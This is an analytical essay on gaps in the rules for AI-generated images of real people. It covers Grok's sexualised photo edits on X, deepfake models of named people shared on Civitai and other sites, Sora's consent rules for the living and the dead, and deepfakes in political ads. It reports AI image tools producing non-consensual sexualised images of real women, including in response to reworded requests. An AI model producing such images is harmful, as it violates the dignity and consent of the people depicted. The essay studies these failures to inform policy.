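The study found that 81% of the people targeted presented as women. It labelled 23% of targets as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model's labels for people's public roles matched human reviewers' labels only 52% of the time.

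Another weakness of a rule about revealing clothes is that few moderators would call a picture of a woman with uncovered hair revealing. In a lawsuit, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl, alleges that users had Grok remove her hijab from a photograph as well as put her in bikinis and lingerie. She says in the complaint that this "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). She also alleges that X at first hid the pictures from her while everyone else could still see them. A court has not yet tested these claims.

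The choice of complaint form can affect whether a platform removes an image. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported intimate images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

### Who answers for Grok's pictures

X says it has "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and child sexual exploitation, and xAI has tried to hold users responsible. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Users are responsible for picking the victim and writing the request, but xAI is also responsible for deciding to let strangers edit other people's photographs and to publish the results automatically.

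Nearly a year later, regulators have made little visible progress on that question. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), but had not reached a decision by early December. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess such risks every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and argues that a platform shouldn't be allowed to omit a service built into its own site. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

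In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. It generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person, unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the service needs age checks. Neither X's restrictions nor Ofcom's powers therefore covered the private app, although users in England and Wales who make such illegal images with it now commit a crime.

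By October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had made no findings. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue.

American states acted later but targeted the product itself. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued the two companies in November. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, both states say the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also says that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. These claims don't depend on who requested an image or who later saw it. Some of the women shown in the images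 are also suing. A federal judge in California has refused to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

The gap in this case was between versions of the same rule. Whether Grok would sexualise somebody's photograph depended on things that made no difference to the person pictured: whether the user was on X or in the app, which country's law applied, and whether the request was for a bikini or a leotard.

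### Downloadable models of named people

xAI could at least change what Grok did overnight. The developer of a downloadable image model has no such control once people run it at home.

People also adapt these models to particular faces, usually with a LoRA, a small add-on file that lets an existing model reproduce one style, object or person. Some makers say they needed as few as 20 photographs of their subject, according to the University of Oxford study *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), and most people with a social media account have posted that many.

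The Oxford researchers counted such models on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image generators. By December 2024 it listed 34,439 models under the tag "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. An initial check suggested that almost all were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Not all were celebrities in the usual sense, as one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

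Hawkins and colleagues then examined 15,349 popular models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing all kinds of AI models. From names and descriptions, they identified 2,083 as deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images. The study is therefore good evidence of which models were available, but weaker evidence of what people made with them.

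Civitai banned showing real people in "any mature or suggestive context" and said that everyone has a right to their own likeness. But the rule covered only pictures displayed on the site, so a model could stay up as long as its sample pictures were decent, whatever it produced on a user's own computer. Civitai applied a distribution test to the wrong thing, checking individual pictures while it distributed models that could make any number of them. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy".

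Hugging Face had the better rule, which banned content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, but the researchers still found nearly 200 deepfake models there. Enforcement made more difference on Civitai. The site banned and actively looked for models designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors, and the researchers found none.

Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. In May it banned all models of real people under pressure from payment companies, 404 Media reported. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for image models that their makers openly advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026.

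Many of these models were also listed on CivArchive, a site that indexes copies of models from elsewhere and publishes no content policy. A large batch of models from Civitai appeared there on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules influenced where developers put their models, but bulk copying by archivists seems more likely than thousands of separate decisions, because so many models arrived in one day and all 8,318 harmful models they found on CivArchive were copies from other sites. Civitai's new rules also did little to stop new uploads to Civitai itself, which gained 451 harmful models in April and 446 in May.

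CivArchive hosted 997 models that had already been removed from Civitai under a ban, and anyone could still get them. The 997 include every kind of harmful model. Most of the 23,947 models in the collection involved sexual content in general or copyrighted characters, and only 935 were likenesses of real people.

The ban may well have removed a great many models, but comparing those 935 with the 34,439 that the Oxford team found can't measure its effect. The Oxford team counted everything with one tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for a list of keywords and kept only models that openly advertised a harmful use.

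Wang and colleagues' results suggest that enforcement could still work at Hugging Face. CivArchive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, many of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers traced 3,820 of those to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face's consent rule already gives it grounds to act on models of real people without judging anyone's purpose.

Users do not always need a powerful computer to run the harmful models. Wang and colleagues found that two companies offered 3,930 of them through their own online services. Such companies can refuse requests and inspect output, as OpenAI can, so rules for hosted services could apply to them directly.

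A refusal from a mainstream app protects the classmate in C, the private bikini edit, from casual users but not from a determined one. Most companies that generate pictures on their own servers refuse to sexualise a photograph of a real person, but people can download models that don't refuse. These models remain available because each site can ban them only from its own pages, and the files are then posted elsewhere.

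### Sora, the living and the dead

OpenAI launched Sora, its video app, in September 2025 with a strict consent rule for living people. A person could record their own face and voice and choose who could use them, and OpenAI blocked videos of public figures who hadn't done so. The block sometimes failed. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in videos without his consent, and OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its controls.

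OpenAI chose the opposite default for historical figures and allowed them, for respectable reasons. Abraham Lincoln can't record a consent video, so requiring one would rule out every history lesson and every joke about him. American defamation law doesn't protect the dead, and people have always invented speech for famous people who have died.

Users who couldn't make videos of living celebrities could still make videos of dead ones. Some made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including one in which he makes monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, had already made the same plea about videos of her father.

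In October OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request, and said that representatives of other historical figures could ask it to exclude them too. This was a concession in D, the video of a dead civil-rights leader telling jokes, but Sora still depicted dead people unless their families objected, while it refused by default to depict living people. Like the opt-out list for ChatGPT's images, this works better for those with lawyers, such as King's estate, than for the families of people who were famous only briefly.

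The opt-out also lets heirs block respectful or politically useful depictions, such as a museum's film, as easily as a racist joke. OpenAI could instead have kept historical figures available and refused degrading videos of them. That would have required it to judge content, which is harder than keeping a list, but the monkey noises would not have been hard to judge.

OpenAI changed its rules for living people again on 23 March 2026. At launch, the company had restricted uploads of photorealistic people. *Creating with Sora safely* allowed users to make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented. A user's attestation is much weaker evidence of consent than a recording by the person concerned.

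OpenAI partly made up for this by limiting what users could do with uploaded photographs. It controlled them more strictly than likenesses people had recorded themselves, and applied even tighter controls to anyone who looked young. It also watermarked every video made from these photographs that a user shared. Allowing uploads but restricting their use is sensible when a company can't verify consent.

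In the same announcement, OpenAI said it took measures to block public figures unless they had recorded their own likeness. Taken literally, that would also cover dead public figures, who can never record one, and would end D entirely. OpenAI didn't say whether it meant this.

Sora became unavailable on 26 April, less than five weeks after the announcement, which left little time to find out. Nobody outside the company knows how often users lied about consent. Closing the app did not remove videos that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere. For most of the time Sora was available, users needed a stranger's agreement to make a convincing video of them, but they could make one of a famous person who had died without anyone's agreement.

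### Jokes, labels and politicians

Political campaigns usually have lawyers and know roughly what the rules allow. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an advert with a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The fake Schumer grins and repeats "every day gets better for us". A small label in the corner says AI made the video.

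The committee had a better defence than most makers of political deepfakes. Schumer had actually said those words, to a reporter who asked about his party's position in the shutdown, and the committee had disclosed its use of AI. Campaigns have always quoted opponents to make them look bad, often in large type over an unflattering photograph, and this isn't generally considered fraud. The committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, told critics that campaigns could "adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose".

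But the video added an invented grin, tone and repetition to the quotation, so viewers saw a man gloating about a shutdown. Kirkpatrick's forged cheque fits the case almost exactly, because the committee took words that Schumer had supplied and forged his performance of them. Printing the quotation would have made the same political point, but less effectively, because it wouldn't have falsely shown him enjoying the words.

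The advert wasn't parody either, unlike E, the campaign parody in a cloned voice. It doesn't exaggerate Schumer enough to signal a joke, so viewers have to notice a label to know it's fake, and that label is far less prominent than the warnings Spearing and colleagues tested.

The White House went further in January 2026, after federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil-rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary at the time, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. The White House then posted an unlabeled version of that photograph in which she is sobbing. Kaelan Dorr, a White House communications official, wrote "The memes will continue" in response to criticism.

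That defence isn't absurd, because the White House's accounts had posted plenty of obviously artificial pictures, including one of Donald Trump as a king, and regular followers may have learned to expect them. Governments are allowed to joke, and a rule forbidding officials to post any altered picture would be silly.

But "meme" is hard to accept as a description of this picture. A viewer who hadn't seen Noem's version couldn't have known that anyone had changed it. The arrest was real and people often cry when arrested, so nothing about the scene would have made viewers suspicious. In this respect the picture was more deceptive than B, the photorealistic arrest of a head of government, which most people would check against the news.

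Germany's constitutional court sided with Ron Sommer over a similar hidden change to his face, even though that change was part of an obvious joke, which this one was not. The usual argument for protecting ridicule doesn't help much either, because the government was mocking a woman it had just arrested and not yet tried.

Adverts made with AI became routine during the midterm campaign. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) cites a count by Poynter, a journalism institute, and reports that spending had risen more than 3,000-fold since 2024. About 90% of the adverts came from groups affiliated with Republicans. The increase implies that spending in 2024 was at most about $62,000, a figure so low that it may partly reflect how few AI adverts anyone identified at the time.

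Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that of 220 AI-made political videos the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October, more than 70% didn't disclose their use of AI. Missing disclosure doesn't by itself make a video deceptive. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage of farms or factories, which misleads nobody about a real person. Others made deepfakes, including one in which a Texas Senate candidate delivers an invented monologue.

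OpenAI's usage policies ban political campaigning, so either the campaigns mostly used other companies' tools or the ban is hard to enforce. The state laws that might have applied were patchy, and courts had already blocked some of the broadest. A campaign that wanted a realistic fake could therefore usually find a tool and a legal argument. The makers in these cases all relied on a word or a mark, "meme" in one case and a corner label in another, to excuse a picture that worked only if viewers believed part of it was real.

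### Kinds of gap

The cases used six kinds of gap, and some used more than one.

| Gap | What the stricter rule covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Grok's account on X | Grok's app and website |
| Country | Places where the picture is illegal | Everywhere else, wherever the person shown lives |
| Wording | Bikinis; indecent sample pictures | Leotards; models that can make indecent pictures |
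| Control | Services that check each request | Files that people run themselves |
| Person | The living, unless they opt in | The dead, unless their heirs opt out |
| Presentation | Fakes offered openly as fact | Realistic fakes called memes or marked in small print |

A company can close the gaps in product and wording by itself, because it writes all the rules involved. xAI could have applied one rule to Grok wherever it runs, and Civitai could have applied its rule on sexual pictures to models as well as to displays. Several sites must act together to close the gap in control, for instance by sharing lists of banned files, as Wang and colleagues propose. Countries will probably never agree on one law, but a company can apply the strictest reasonable rule worldwide to content that has little value in any country.

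The remaining two gaps are harder to close because there are good reasons for treating the cases differently. People should have more freedom to depict historical figures than living strangers, and satire should be allowed more freedom than fraud. Removing these distinctions would suppress a good deal of legitimate speech.

### What these cases can't show about frequency

These incidents became famous because they were large, involved well-known people or came from a government. They show that people have used gaps in the rules, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

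Grok's output on X was unusually easy to count because it was public. But X refused Fontana and colleagues' request for research access, so they sampled public replies using their own accounts and could not see private use or later sharing. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and says that X blocked research into that wider problem too. The figures for Grok may therefore make it look like the whole problem because its output was visible.

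For downloadable models, the only figures are download counts. Someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures, and neither leaves a public record. The known examples of fake political adverts probably underrepresent the convincing ones, because researchers find labelled and clumsy fakes most easily.

Nobody has a good count of harmless uses either. The estimates for Grok cover the number of sexual pictures, but not how many of the rest were jokes that their subjects enjoyed.
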